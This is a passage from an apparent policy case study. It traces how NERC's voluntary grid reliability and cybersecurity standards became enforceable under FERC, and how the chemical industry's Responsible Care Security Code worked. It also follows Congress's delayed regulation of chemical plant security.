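To penalize a company, NERC must give it notice and a chance for a hearing, then file the case with FERC. The penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after filing. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. Asking for a review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. A penalty can be up to about $1 million a day, but it must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take into account the company's efforts to fix it. FERC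 can also investigate and penalize companies without waiting for NERC.

Section 215 does not allow NERC or FERC to order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line. Congress left those decisions largely to the states and the companies. After the blackout, many people wanted new plants and lines as well as enforceable rules. Many of the country's high-voltage lines dated from the 1950s, and some industry estimates put the cost of modernizing the system at about $100 billion. States can keep their own reliability rules as long as they do not conflict with the federal standards, and New York may set stricter ones if they do not reduce reliability elsewhere.

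### From the law to enforcement

FERC had mainly regulated energy markets until then, and it had to set up a new Office of Electric Reliability. NERC applied for certification on April 4, 2006, and submitted 102 standards, the 90 from Version 0 and 12 newer ones. FERC certified it on July 20. Troutman calls NERC the only obvious candidate, since no other organization had comparable standards or experience.

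NERC also sought recognition from eight Canadian provinces and Canada's National Energy Board, because section 215 did not apply in Canada. By the end of 2006, it had signed agreements with Ontario, Québec, Nova Scotia and the board. On January 1, 2007, the North American Electric Reliability Council became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

In April 2007, a month after approving the first standards, FERC allowed NERC to delegate monitoring and enforcement to eight regional organizations, which NERC would oversee. The task force had found the old regional audits uneven, and the new law held regional enforcers to much the same tests of ability and fairness as NERC. In May, FERC approved more than 700 ratings that classify individual requirements as low, medium or high risk, so that penalties can reflect the danger.

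The standards became enforceable on June 18, 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. About half of that time passed before Congress acted, and the rest went into building the system the law required.

### One rule, from draft to fine

In April 2004, the task force reported that NERC had no standard for clearing vegetation. NERC's own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), held the organizations in charge of clearing trees responsible and said that blaming the tree "serves no useful purpose". FERC sent Congress a report on vegetation clearing that September.

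Version 0 mostly restated existing rules, so NERC had to write a separate tree standard, FAC-003-1, which was probably among the 12 newer standards it submitted in 2006. FAC-003-1 mainly required each transmission owner to develop a program for managing vegetation and then carry it out (FERC, 2007). Much of the standard therefore holds a company to its own plan. The law also told federal agencies to speed up approvals for utilities that needed to reach lines on federal land to clear trees.

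On August 15, 2007, two months after the standards became enforceable, Baltimore Gas & Electric lost a line because a tree was too close to it. The company had known about the tree but left it alone because a neighboring homeowner asked it to, according to *NERC Case Notes*, a summary of penalty cases by the law firm White & Case. The task force had already found that utilities often did not use their full legal rights to clear trees because landowners objected. Under the voluntary rules, a utility could avoid an argument by giving in to a homeowner without risking a fine, but the new rules made fines possible.

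The regional enforcer set Baltimore Gas & Electric's penalty at $180,000, less than a fifth of the maximum for a single day, taking into account that the company had a plan, had reported itself and had acted quickly to fix the problem. NERC filed the case with FERC on June 4, 2008, almost ten months after the outage, as part of its first group of 37 penalty notices. FERC issued its *Guidance Order on Reliability Notices of Penalty* (2008) on July 3.

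The 37 notices covered 106 violations, but only one other company had to pay a fine, $75,000, also for breaking the tree standard. The fines totaled $255,000, according to Electricity Forum's *NERC submits first set of violation notices*. Most of the other violations were administrative, and NERC issued those notices without a fine.

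## What did the grid's voluntary cybersecurity standard require?

Unlike the tree-clearing rule, the grid's first cybersecurity standard, Urgent Action 1200, did not grow out of the 2003 blackout, although some histories connect the two. The industry first voted on the standard in May 2003, and NERC's board approved it on August 13, the day before the blackout.

### Where the standard came from

FERC had raised the subject the year before, in July 2002, when it proposed a standard design for wholesale power markets that included cybersecurity provisions, some of them in an Appendix G. Its staff scheduled a conference on those provisions for that December, according to FERC's *Remedying Undue Discrimination Through Open Access Transmission Service* (2002). Miller, then a security specialist at the utility PacifiCorp, later audited companies against today's binding standards. In *How it started,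 where it's going*, he calls the appendix the earliest ancestor of those standards and remembers it as about 14 pages at the end of an 800-page document. In April 2003, FERC issued a white paper on how it would change the market design, according to a FERC notice from that month, but the design eventually failed.

By then, an industry advisory group had drafted a standard of its own. Miller recalls that the blackout brought people back together to write Urgent Action 1200, but he must have the order wrong, since NERC asked for votes three months before the blackout. *What Is NERC CIP*, a history by the security vendor Industrial Defender, more plausibly claims that the blackout put the standard "on the map". The blackout also shaped later policy. Thirteen of the task force's 46 recommendations concerned cybersecurity, and section 215 later made binding rules possible.

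NERC's *Request to Approve Proposed Cyber Security Standard* (2003), a letter to voters from Charles Noble of ISO New England, who chaired the drafting team, explains the reasons for acting that year. That January, an internet worm called SQL Slammer had left two organizations unable to run the grid from their main control centers for several hours. No customers lost power, but people who studied the incidents believed the proposed measures would have prevented at least one of them. Noble expected major attacks to increase from one or two a year to two or more a month, rather than a single "Pearl Harbor" attack.

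Noble also warned that if the industry did nothing, the federal government or several states might impose their own requirements. Utilities had founded NERC in 1968 under similar pressure.

### A temporary rule

NERC's ordinary process for adopting standards could take two years or more, a delay Noble called an unacceptable risk. The urgent-action procedure was faster, but a standard passed this way expired after one year and could be extended for only one more year, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2005). Noble therefore requested a permanent replacement on May 2, 2003, ten days before voting opened on the temporary standard.

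NERC exceeded the limit on Urgent Action 1200. NERC lists renewals in both 2004 and 2005, and the standard stayed in effect until June 1, 2006, almost three years after the board approved it.

The May ballot produced the required two-thirds majority, weighted by industry segment. NERC's practice was to hold a second vote if anyone voted no and gave reasons, as many had. NERC's *Conference Call with Voters Submitting Comments and Negative Votes* (2003) summarizes the drafting team's June 16 call with the objectors. In their written comments, the objectors had called the text ambiguous and questioned the background checks, the reporting duties and the use of the urgent procedure.

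The team left the standard's text alone and changed the plan for checking compliance. All the companies named in the standard were still expected to follow it, but only two kinds of organization would have to report whether they did:

- control areas, which kept generation and demand in balance across a territory;
- reliability coordinators, such as MISO, which watched over wider regions.

This change won some votes but drew objections from other voters. The Northeast Power Coordinating Council's representative said it was critical to gaining support and that his council would reconsider its no vote. Kevin Perry of the Southwest Power Pool thought the standard was now "too watered-down" to achieve its purpose. Linda Campbell of Florida's regional council asked how companies would know that background checks applied only to new hires when the text did not say so. Others objected that people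 were voting for a rule that would not be enforced against them. The industry approved the standard on the second ballot.

### What companies had to do

Urgent Action 1200 had 16 sections, listed in *NERC Cyber Security Standards and August 14th Blackout Implications* (2004) by Weiss, an engineer at the consulting firm KEMA. The standard required a company to write a cybersecurity policy and identify its "critical cyber assets", the computer systems whose compromise could threaten the grid. The company had to define an electronic and a physical boundary around those systems, and control and monitor access across both. Other sections covered staff screening and training, protection of sensitive information, security testing, responses to electronic and physical intrusions, and recovery.

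The systems management section was the most technically detailed, covering passwords, unused accounts and network ports, dial-up modems, firewalls, software patches, antivirus programs and logs. Weiss warned that some of these measures were poorly suited to control equipment. For example, antivirus software could affect a control system's performance, and power plants and substations might have no firewalls to manage.

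Most of these duties depended on which systems a company called critical, and companies largely decided that for themselves. When a Florida utility's representative said on the June call that not all critical cyber assets affect the bulk grid, the drafting team replied, "The entity decides what a critical cyber asset is." The team suggested using an asset's effect on the bulk grid as a baseline, but the standard did not require this. A company that listed few systems would have little to protect under the rest of the standard.

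The standard also covered only control centers. It exempted power plants, substations, and the grid's remotely operated controls and relays, according to OODA Loop's *Protecting power grid seen as a slow process* (2004), which summarizes a SecurityFocus report. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute told SecurityFocus that the standard "doesn't go far enough".

Ingold, an engineer quoted in the trade magazine Control, went further, saying that the definition of a critical cyber asset excluded distributed control systems, which run processes inside a plant, and other control systems. Weiss described the standard as meant for operational systems, not office computing. The two accounts are compatible if the standard covered control-center computers but not control equipment in the field.

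Urgent Action 1200 left out much of the equipment in the field, where some of the best-known weaknesses were. A 1997 assessment by a federal advisory committee had found flaws in the computer systems controlling generators, switching stations and substations, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NERC Acts on Electronic Security Concerns*. Anyone with the right phone number could trip some circuit breakers, and companies had not changed some remote-access passwords in years.

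### How self-certification worked

Companies had until the first quarter of 2004 to return their first forms, and they updated them in the first quarters of 2005 and 2006. The forms went to NERC's regional councils, which kept individual answers confidential and passed combined results to NERC. Power plant and transmission line owners and operators that were not control areas or reliability coordinators could decline to fill one in, even if their regional council asked.

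NERC's *Urgent Action Cyber Security Standard Implementation Plan Update* (2004) calls the standard "mandatory" for control areas and reliability coordinators but rules out audits, letters of non-compliance and fines. Some voters had wanted these limits. On the June call, Barry Gee of the utility National Grid said monetary sanctions were not appropriate, and the drafting team replied that it and NERC's board agreed.

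A company that admitted falling short faced no consequences, so it had less reason to lie on the form but also little reason to fix the problem. NERC planned to use the results to judge whether the industry was "substantially compliant". NERC does not appear to have published the totals, so outsiders cannot tell how many organizations complied.

The other evidence is anecdotal. Weeks after the first forms were due, Weiss described the industry as "all over the map", with little sharing of information. Miller recalls that his managers at PacifiCorp did not believe the rules would ever become enforceable, because NERC's rules had always been voluntary. Weiss worked for a firm that advised utilities, and Miller was describing one company many years later, so neither account shows how common the problem was.

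### Writing the permanent standard

While the temporary standard was in force, work continued on a permanent replacement, which initially had a wider scope. NERC's revised *Standard Authorization Request Form* (November 2003) listed power plant control and substation automation among the functions that would make a system critical. Weiss noted that the temporary standard, Urgent Action 1200, also failed to address several of the blackout task force's recommendations, including regular risk assessments, the detection of wireless intrusions and stronger forensic ability.

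Some utilities thought the request already went too far. Alan Boesch of the Nebraska Public Power District called parts of it "too prescriptive" and asked the drafting team to start over, according to NERC's *Drafting Team responses to comments received during first posting* (2003). The team declined, saying it had learned a good deal from writing the urgent standard.

In September 2004, NERC published a full draft, Standard 1300, which condensed the old 16 sections into eight. More than 70 organizations sent in almost 430 comments, totaling about 700 pages. In January 2005, NERC turned the eight sections into separate standards, CIP-002 to CIP-009, because its new format did not allow sections within a standard.

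The January draft clarified many requirements and loosened some. It removed references to penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, but kept a requirement for vulnerability testing. It excluded nuclear facilities. It also exempted companies from seven of the eight standards if they found that they had no critical cyber assets. This spared small utilities pointless paperwork, but it also gave every company a reason to conclude that it had none. The drafting team also resisted some requests for stricter rules, such as mandatory drug screening.

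The eight standards replaced Urgent Action 1200 on June 1, 2006. They were still voluntary, and NERC did not submit them to FERC for approval until August 28.

### FERC's objections

FERC's staff published a preliminary assessment of the eight standards in December 2006. The following July, FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007) proposed approving all eight and ordering NERC to improve them. FERC called the standards the most thorough attempt so far to address grid cybersecurity, but worried that rules that were too prescriptive would not suit companies with very different systems, while rules that were too vague would be hard to enforce and would allow poor security.

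FERC approved the standards on January 18, 2008, in Order No. 706. It also told NERC to remove several ways for companies to avoid the requirements, which FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) describes:

- NERC had to delete language that let companies apply the standards according to "reasonable business judgment".
- It had to remove exceptions that let a company accept a risk instead of meeting a requirement.
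- A company could still claim that a measure was not technically feasible, but only under specific conditions that NERC had to write.
- Someone outside the company had to review its list of critical assets.

The first two loopholes would have made it hard to impose penalties, since a company could have defended almost any omission as a business decision. FERC wrote that a mandatory standard should not reflect the "lowest common denominator" needed for industry consensus. But FERC could not rewrite the text, so it approved the standards with the loopholes and left NERC to remove them through its voting process. NERC took out "reasonable business judgment" in its first round of revisions, according to Electricity Forum's *Strengthened cyber security standards approved*.

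### The temporary and binding versions compared

The 2008 standards covered nearly all the same subjects as Urgent Action 1200. The larger changes were in who and what the standards applied to, and in the consequences for companies that ignored them.

| | Urgent Action 1200 | First binding CIP standards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Section 215, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
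| Companies | Control areas, reliability coordinators, and owners and operators of transmission and generation | 11 categories of companies, with nuclear facilities excluded |
| Places | Control centers | Control centers, power plants and substations, where critical |
| Choosing what is critical | Company decides | Company decides, using a documented risk-based method (CIP-002) |
| Management | Security policy, information protection | Adds formal governance and change control (CIP-003) |
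| Staff | Screening and training | Identity and criminal record checks, training (CIP-004) |
| Electronic access | Boundary, access controls, monitoring | Same subjects (CIP-005) |
| Physical access | Boundary, access controls, monitoring | Adds a physical security plan (CIP-006) |
| Computer systems | Systems management, test procedures | Extends to non-critical systems inside the electronic boundary (CIP-007) |
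| Incidents | Plans for electronic and physical intrusions, reporting | Classification, response and reporting (CIP-008) |
| Recovery | Recovery plans | Recovery plans, tested annually (CIP-009) |
| Checking | Self-certification without audits | Audits, after a phase-in |

The binding definition in CIP-002 also had a gap. A system essential to a critical site counted as a critical cyber asset only if it communicated in certain ways, such as through a routable protocol (one that carries messages between networks), according to *CIP-002*, a guide by the software vendor TIBCO.

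The new rules also took effect slowly. NERC's plan, which FERC approved, gave companies about three years to comply in full, with a separate timetable for those that had already self-certified under Urgent Action 1200. In a 2005 draft, NERC defined a "substantially compliant" company as one that had begun to carry out its plan to comply. To be "auditably compliant," a company had to meet the full requirement and be able to prove it. Ingold put the deadline for auditable compliance at the end of 2010, more than seven years after NERC's board had approved the urgent standard.

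## What did the chemical industry's own security code require, and whom did it reach?

ACC adopted its Security Code a year before NERC adopted its temporary cybersecurity standard, Urgent Action 1200. On paper, the code had a stronger outside check. ACC members had to invite an outsider, such as a local police officer or firefighter, to confirm the security upgrades at their more dangerous plants, while utilities certified their own compliance with NERC's standard. But the outsider's job was narrow, and most sites that held dangerous chemicals belonged to companies outside ACC.

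### From Bhopal to the Security Code

The industry added the code to Responsible Care, a program of environmental, health and safety rules it had created after losing public trust. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 16,000 people. The next year, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, suggested that a similar disaster could happen in the United States. The share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, according to *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, von Knebel's case study of what the chemical industry can teach about AI standards.

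A single company could do little about this. Dow Canada found in the early 1980s that people within six kilometers of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people farther away judged it by the whole industry. A careful company's reputation therefore suffered from the failures of careless ones, which gave the large firms a reason to raise standards across the industry. In a chapter on trade association codes, Nash finds that associations have taken on this role only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

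Canada's chemical association was the first to make Responsible Care compulsory for its members. ACC, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, followed in 1988, according to Chemical Processing's *Taking and Sharing Responsibility* (2002). Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had some version of it by 2000.

American members had to accept the program to stay in the association, but for years no outsider checked what they did. Each company rated itself annually on a six-point scale that ran from "no action" to reassessing practices already in place. A voluntary peer review began in 1996, and about 60 percent of members took part. ACC officials told GAO that, as of April 2002, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply. Von Knebel points out that this could mean either that the program was not enforced or that every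 member was complying. The public could not tell which, because companies graded themselves.

By 2000, government rules already mandated about 75 percent of what Responsible Care required, up from about 13 percent in its early years. But federal law still left security mostly to the companies.

ACC had started drafting security guidelines before September 11, 2001. It published them that October with the Chlorine Institute and the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, and a companion set on transportation followed in November. Both sets were voluntary. In January 2002, ACC's board decided to make security a condition of membership, and it adopted the Security Code on June 5.

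### One plant under the code

The code had 13 "management practices", most of them a single sentence long. They covered leadership, threat analysis, security measures, cybersecurity, documentation, training, communication, responses to threats and incidents, audits, outside verification, changes at the site and continuous improvement. None set a level of security that a plant had to reach. The American Chemistry Council's *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care Security Code of Management Practices* (2002) gave nearly 300 pages of advice and sample policies, but the council wrote that these were "in no way intended to establish a standard".

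The firm obligations were to rank every site by risk, assess its vulnerabilities, make upgrades and have someone verify them, all by fixed dates. ACC's guide shows how the ranking worked with an imaginary plant that has four hazardous processes. The company gives each process a score from 1 to 4 on three scales:

- **Ease of attack** (ACC's label is "difficulty"). A 1 means the attack would take a coordinated team with special training, and a 4 means one person with readily available equipment could do it.
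- **Severity**, based on how many people live within range. For a toxic gas, a 4 means 100,000 or more.
- **Attractiveness**, based on how much economic damage and public attention an attack would cause.

| Process | Ease of attack | Severity | Attractiveness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable chemical A, in an unsecured area | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Toxic chemical B, in a highly secured area | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
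| Highly toxic chemical C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Highly toxic chemical D, which reacts with water | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The plant takes the score of its worst process, 11 out of a possible 12, which puts it in Tier 1, the most urgent group. Because the scores are added, chemicals A and B tie at 7, although a release of B would threaten at least 100,000 people and a fire or explosion of A would threaten between 100 and 1,000. Good existing security could offset an enormous potential harm. This mattered less than it might have, because among the top three tiers the ranking mostly decided which plants went first.

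Tier 4 was for sites whose processes fell outside the stricter parts of EPA's accident rules. These sites did a simpler assessment and needed no outside verification, but companies were supposed to move a site to a higher tier if their engineers saw a danger the accident rules had missed.

| Tier | Vulnerability assessment | Security upgrades | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 31, 2002 | December 31, 2003 | March 31, 2004 |
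| 2 | June 30, 2003 | June 30, 2004 | September 30, 2004 |
| 3 | December 31, 2003 | December 31, 2004 | March 31, 2005 |
| 4 | December 31, 2003 (simpler version) | December 31, 2004 | None |

The guide gives the Tier 1 verification date as March 31, 2003, nine months before the upgrades were due. ACC allowed three months for verification after the upgrade deadline, so it must have meant 2004.

The example plant would have had about six months to assess its vulnerabilities. It could use a method that Sandia National Laboratories had developed with the Justice Department, one from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety, or a company's own method if the center judged it equivalent. Both published methods followed roughly the same steps. A team looked at the chemicals on site, the existing protections and the plant's appeal as a target. The team then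 worked through imagined attacks to see where the protections would fail, and chose measures to detect or delay an attacker or limit the damage.

The Sandia method depended on information about likely attackers, and industry officials told GAO that the government gave them too little of it. Plants often had to guess whom they were defending against. These officials also thought that some threats, such as a hijacked airliner, would cost too much to prepare for.

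The plant then had until the end of 2003 to act on its findings. To protect chemical D, it could add fences, cameras and guards, or it could change its process to hold less of the chemical or replace it with something safer. Companies had to consider the second approach, known as inherently safer technology, but did not have to adopt it. Industry officials told GAO that such changes could be very expensive and might only move the danger elsewhere, since a plant that stores less of a chemical may need more truck or rail deliveries. The upgrades GAO's auditors saw on their visits were mostly fences, cameras, guards, vehicle inspections and tighter access controls.

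### What the verifiers checked

Responsible Care had never required outside verification. ACC added the requirement because people it consulted kept saying the code would not be credible without it. Each company chose its own verifier. ACC suggested firefighters, police, state emergency planners, insurance auditors and security consultants, and warned companies to be careful about using a consultant already working for them.

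The verifier confirmed that the company had made the physical upgrades it chose. In the example plant, a fire chief might walk the site and check that the new fence and cameras were there, but would not judge whether they were enough or whether the company had assessed its vulnerabilities properly. ACC encouraged companies to consult verifiers early, but said explicitly that this gave verifiers no say in the decisions.

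Changes to the manufacturing process were exempt from outside verification, as were cybersecurity measures and security in shipping and sales. ACC explained that checking them took special expertise and could expose confidential business information. As a result, someone outside the company had to confirm a fence around the tank, but not the replacement of chemical D altogether, which might be the most effective way for the plant to protect its neighbors.

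Verification also happened only once, and later upgrades did not need it. The verifier did not have to sign anything. The company recorded who had visited, when, and their general conclusions. A plant whose assessment called for few physical upgrades could pass with little to show a verifier.

Companies reported their progress to ACC in statements signed by an executive, but ACC did not check these reports or judge whether a plant's measures were adequate, according to GAO. Separately, ACC was replacing the self-ratings in Responsible Care with outside certification of each company's management system. Under the new audits, which began in 2004, a company with more than 40 sites had to have at least eight of them inspected, and ACC could remove a company that failed to get certified. But companies chose and hired their own auditors.

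### Whom the code reached

In July 2005, two weeks after the final deadline, an ACC managing director told senators that the code had worked. He testified that all 2,040 of the members' facilities had completed their vulnerability assessments, that virtually all had completed verification, and that members had spent more than $2 billion since September 11 (Durbin 2005, *Chemical Facility Security*).

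These are the industry's own figures, and the spending covers plant security as well as safety and security measures for products, supply chains and nearby communities. It averages about $1 million for each of the 2,040 facilities. GAO's count was roughly 1,000, about half as many, because it included only members' sites that had to file accident plans with EPA. ACC's ranking also covered laboratories, pilot plants and other lower-hazard sites, so many of the 2,040 were probably in Tier 4, where a simpler assessment was enough and no outsider had to visit.

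Durbin told the senators that GAO had "verified" progress under the code in a March 2005 report, but the sentence he quoted said only that all ten chemical facilities GAO visited "reported making significant progress". For its 2003 audit, GAO picked 27 high-risk plants and sent the list to ACC, which found eight willing to host a visit. GAO staff went to six of those and to one plant they had contacted themselves. The ACC plants were on schedule, but plants that volunteer for a federal visit are probably better prepared than average.

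Even if every ACC member had followed the code fully, most of the danger would have remained, because members ran only 7 percent of the sites on EPA's list, though they made about 90 percent of the country's basic industrial chemicals. ACC tried to extend the code to others. Almost 90 partner companies, mainly in transportation, agreed to follow Responsible Care, and the Fertilizer Institute wrote a similar code that only encouraged its members to assess their vulnerabilities. GAO could not establish how fully any of these groups had implemented their codes.

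No federal agency was keeping track either. EPA had made informal visits to about 30 high-risk plants, but plants could decline to meet its staff, and the agency had no plans to record what security measures the industry adopted. Congress had ordered the Justice Department to study the industry's vulnerabilities. The department sent an interim report nearly two years late, based on 11 plants, and never finished the final one. GAO concluded in 2003 that the extent of security preparedness was unknown. The secretary of homeland security and the head of EPA both praised the industry's work but said that voluntary efforts alone were not enough.

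By 2005, according to Durbin, Robert Stephan, an acting under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, estimated that about 20 percent of high-risk facilities had not taken steps comparable to those of ACC's members. ACC wanted a federal law by then, so it had reason to repeat this figure, which made its members look responsible and suggested that a gap remained. If the estimate was right, either many companies outside ACC had improved their security without an association forcing them to, or Stephan's "high-risk" group was much smaller than EPA's 15,000 sites and included a larger share of ACC members. The 7 percent and 20 percent figures measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one figure for coverage.

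The code gained legal force in some places. A 2002 maritime security law put about 240 chemical plants, including most of the largest, under Coast Guard regulation, and the Coast Guard accepted the Security Code as one way to meet its requirements. Baltimore did the same in a local ordinance, and Maryland passed a law that mirrored the code. At plants covered by these rules, regulators could require measures that ACC could only ask its members to report.

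### What Responsible Care's record suggests

Attacks on American chemical plants are so rare that counting them cannot show whether the Security Code worked. The Justice Department knew of at least two attempts to release chemicals in the late 1990s. Researchers have much better data on pollution, which companies in Responsible Care had promised to reduce since 1988.

In 2000, King and Lenox tested two predictions about Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Supporters expected shared norms and peer pressure to improve companies' behavior. Critics expected some companies to join for the reputation and then do little, since nobody would punish them. King and Lenox found no evidence that the program had sped up its members' progress, and members were improving their relative environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. They concluded that self-regulation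 is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

Such comparisons can mislead because members may differ from nonmembers to begin with. Heavy polluters have the most to gain from a better reputation, so they may be keener to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect whether a firm joins but not otherwise affect how much a plant pollutes.

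They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent relative to similar plants owned by nonmembers. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of typical reductions. The estimate depends on the instruments being valid, which nobody can fully test. But it is consistent with the earlier study, and neither study found evidence that the program reduced pollution.

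ACC's defenders replied that the program had changed. In October 2002, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article about Lenox's research in Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, reported the industry's answer that "a new mandatory security program with third-party verification has been implemented", though the first verification deadline was still 17 months away.

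Outside certification does not seem to have changed the pollution results much. In preliminary work, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions fell relative to other chemical plants' after ACC introduced certification in 2005. But members still polluted more than nonmembers, and their emissions did not fall any faster than before. A 2019 study that von Knebel quotes found no discernible effect of certification on emissions.

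These studies are only indirect evidence about the Security Code. They measure pollution, and the two that cover the original program use data from before the code existed, when Responsible Care had no fixed upgrade deadlines and no required outside check. Companies also have some reason of their own to prevent an attack, which would destroy their plant and perhaps kill their workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. But plants report many of their toxic releases to the government, so neighbors and researchers can see who is falling behind. Because security plans are secret, a company can more easily do little about security without anyone noticing.

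Accidents would be a closer comparison, because an accident and an attack can release the same chemical. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied Responsible Care's effect on accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. But fewer accidents would be weak evidence of protection against attackers, just as fewer tree-related outages would be on the grid.

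The studies are more useful as evidence of how ACC enforces its programs. The same association ran both programs, and its main penalty in both was expulsion, which it had never used. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and often have third parties check compliance. Congress was considering plant security bills when ACC adopted the Security Code, so the threat of regulation was present. The code also had a third-party check, but, as the example plant shows, it covered only part of what mattered.

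### The 2021 revision

ACC still requires its members to follow the code. It revised the code in 2021, cutting the 13 practices to 10 and putting more emphasis on cybersecurity and how it interacts with physical security. Members must now also plan for security crises.

The revised code is looser about verification. A company must periodically assess whether its security system is effective, which is broader than checking that a fence exists. But it can do this through its own tests, drills or audits instead of an outside review.

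The American Chemistry Council's *Security Code* (2024) reports that ACC members have spent more than $27 billion on security since September 2001, including more than $2 billion in 2023. The 2023 amount roughly matches what Durbin reported for the first four years after the attacks. Like the 2005 figure, the total comes from the industry itself, and it measures spending, not how well plants could withstand an attack.

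## Why did Congress take five years to regulate chemical plant security?

On October 31, 2001, Senator Jon Corzine, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Chemical Security Act (S. 1602), which would have made plant security compulsory. ACC adopted its Security Code seven months later, in June 2002. That year Congress passed laws covering drinking water systems and plants in ports. It gave no agency authority over security at other chemical sites until October 2006, when it included a short provision in a spending law.

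Three disputes took up much of that time: whether the government could make plants use safer chemicals and processes, which agency should be in charge, and, toward the end, whether federal law should override stricter state rules.

### A unanimous vote and a lost bill

The first version of Corzine's bill would have made companies replace some hazardous chemicals with less harmful ones and fined violators up to $25,000 a day, according to *Chemical Reaction* (2003), a report by the watchdog group Common Cause. The Bush administration did not take a clear position. EHS Today's *Bush Administration Sits Out Debate On New Chemical Safety Rules* reported that neither Christine Todd Whitman, who ran EPA, nor the attorney general accepted an invitation to testify at the first hearing.

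The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works softened the bill and approved it 19–0 on July 25, 2002. The committee's *Chemical Security Act of 2002* (2002) explains that, under the revised text, EPA would consult the White House's Office of Homeland Security and pick "high-priority" sites from the 15,000 that already filed accident plans. Each selected site would have to assess its vulnerabilities, write a plan to reduce them, and send the assessment and plan to EPA, which could order corrections.

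The plan had to include "safer design and maintenance" as far as practicable, and the committee meant "practicable" to take account of cost. Ways to meet this duty included inherently safer technology, leak containment, buffer zones and ordinary security measures. ACC members could seek early approval of the assessments they were already doing, but belonging to a voluntary program would not exempt anyone from the law.

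The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost companies less than $115 million a year. It assumed that EPA would not force companies to redesign processes or switch materials, because EPA had said it did not expect to. But the bill gave EPA that power, and a later administrator could have used it, so the companies' worry about this was reasonable.

Senators also disagreed about the bill despite voting for it unanimously. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, had offered an amendment to exempt companies from many federal regulations if they followed industry security guidelines. According to *Chemical Reaction*, he withdrew it and voted yes on the understanding that Corzine would negotiate with Republicans before taking the bill further.

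During the August recess, more than two dozen trade associations, led by ACC and the American Petroleum Institute, lobbied senators to drop the bill. They argued that ACC's code would improve security sooner than new regulations could. The National Association of Manufacturers said the bill would disrupt improvements already under way, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry pans new EPA security proposal for refineries and chemical plants* (2002). The National Propane Gas Association called the bill "Stalinesque".

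On September 10, Inhofe and five other Republicans on the committee wrote to their colleagues that the bill "misses the mark". All six had voted for it in July. Corzine still hoped to add it to the law creating the Department of Homeland Security, but his amendment was one of about 300, and a dispute over workers' rights stalled the Senate bill. After the November elections, the Senate accepted the House's version, which had no chemical provision.

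Corzine told the Senate a year later that he had expected a bipartisan law "until the lobbyists went to work" (Congressional Record, 2003). Common Cause found that ACC and its members had given more than $50 million to federal candidates and parties since 1995.

That total is weak evidence for why senators changed their positions between July and September. It includes money from General Electric, Eli Lilly and large oil companies, which wanted many other things from Congress. John Warner of Virginia, who had received more from the group than anyone else on the committee, did not sign the letter. The six who did sign had received most of their money before they voted yes. The organized campaign in August better explains the change, and Corzine's amendment might have failed anyway because of the fight over the homeland security bill.

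### The Clean Air Act option

While the Senate worked on Corzine's bill, EPA considered regulating plants without a new law. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act included a "general duty" clause requiring sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals to prevent catastrophic releases. Congress had accidents in mind, but GAO reported that EPA believed the act could be interpreted to cover attacks too. Whitman and Tom Ridge, then White House homeland security director, planned to use it to make plants study their vulnerabilities. They were preparing to announce this in the summer of 2002 when the White House changed its mind, according to Type Investigations' *Dick Cheney's Dangerous Son-in-Law* (2007), a critical account of the administration's role. Whitman confirmed on October 2 that the administration had dropped the idea.

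The people involved disagree about the reason. Richard Falkenrath, a White House homeland security official at the time, told Type Investigations that everyone at the table expected the industry to sue and EPA to lose. He said government lawyers thought a rule this large needed specific permission from Congress. Bob Bostock, Whitman's homeland security adviser, told the Center for Public Integrity that EPA was less afraid of losing than of spending years in court while the problem went unaddressed.

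Whitman has given two accounts of the decision. In a 2012 letter urging EPA to use the clause, she wrote that she had decided legislation was the best alternative, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Former Bush EPA chief sounds alarm on chemical security*. Later that year she said the White House had blocked her plan. Both accounts could be true if she settled on legislation after the White House objected.

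Falkenrath's legal view deserves some weight because he held to it after he left the government and began criticizing its record. In his 2005 Senate testimony, *Statement of Richard A Falkenrath*, he called the Clean Air Act argument legally "suspect", though no court ever ruled on it. Bostock's fear of delay looks weaker in hindsight, since Congress took another four years to act. A lawsuit might have ended sooner, although a judge could have blocked the rule in the meantime.

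### The White House and the 2003 bills

After giving up on using the Clean Air Act, the administration said it wanted a new law. In an October 2002 letter to the Washington Post, Whitman and Ridge called voluntary efforts insufficient. EPA, the White House and other agencies spent nearly a year on a proposal that would have given EPA authority over plant security.

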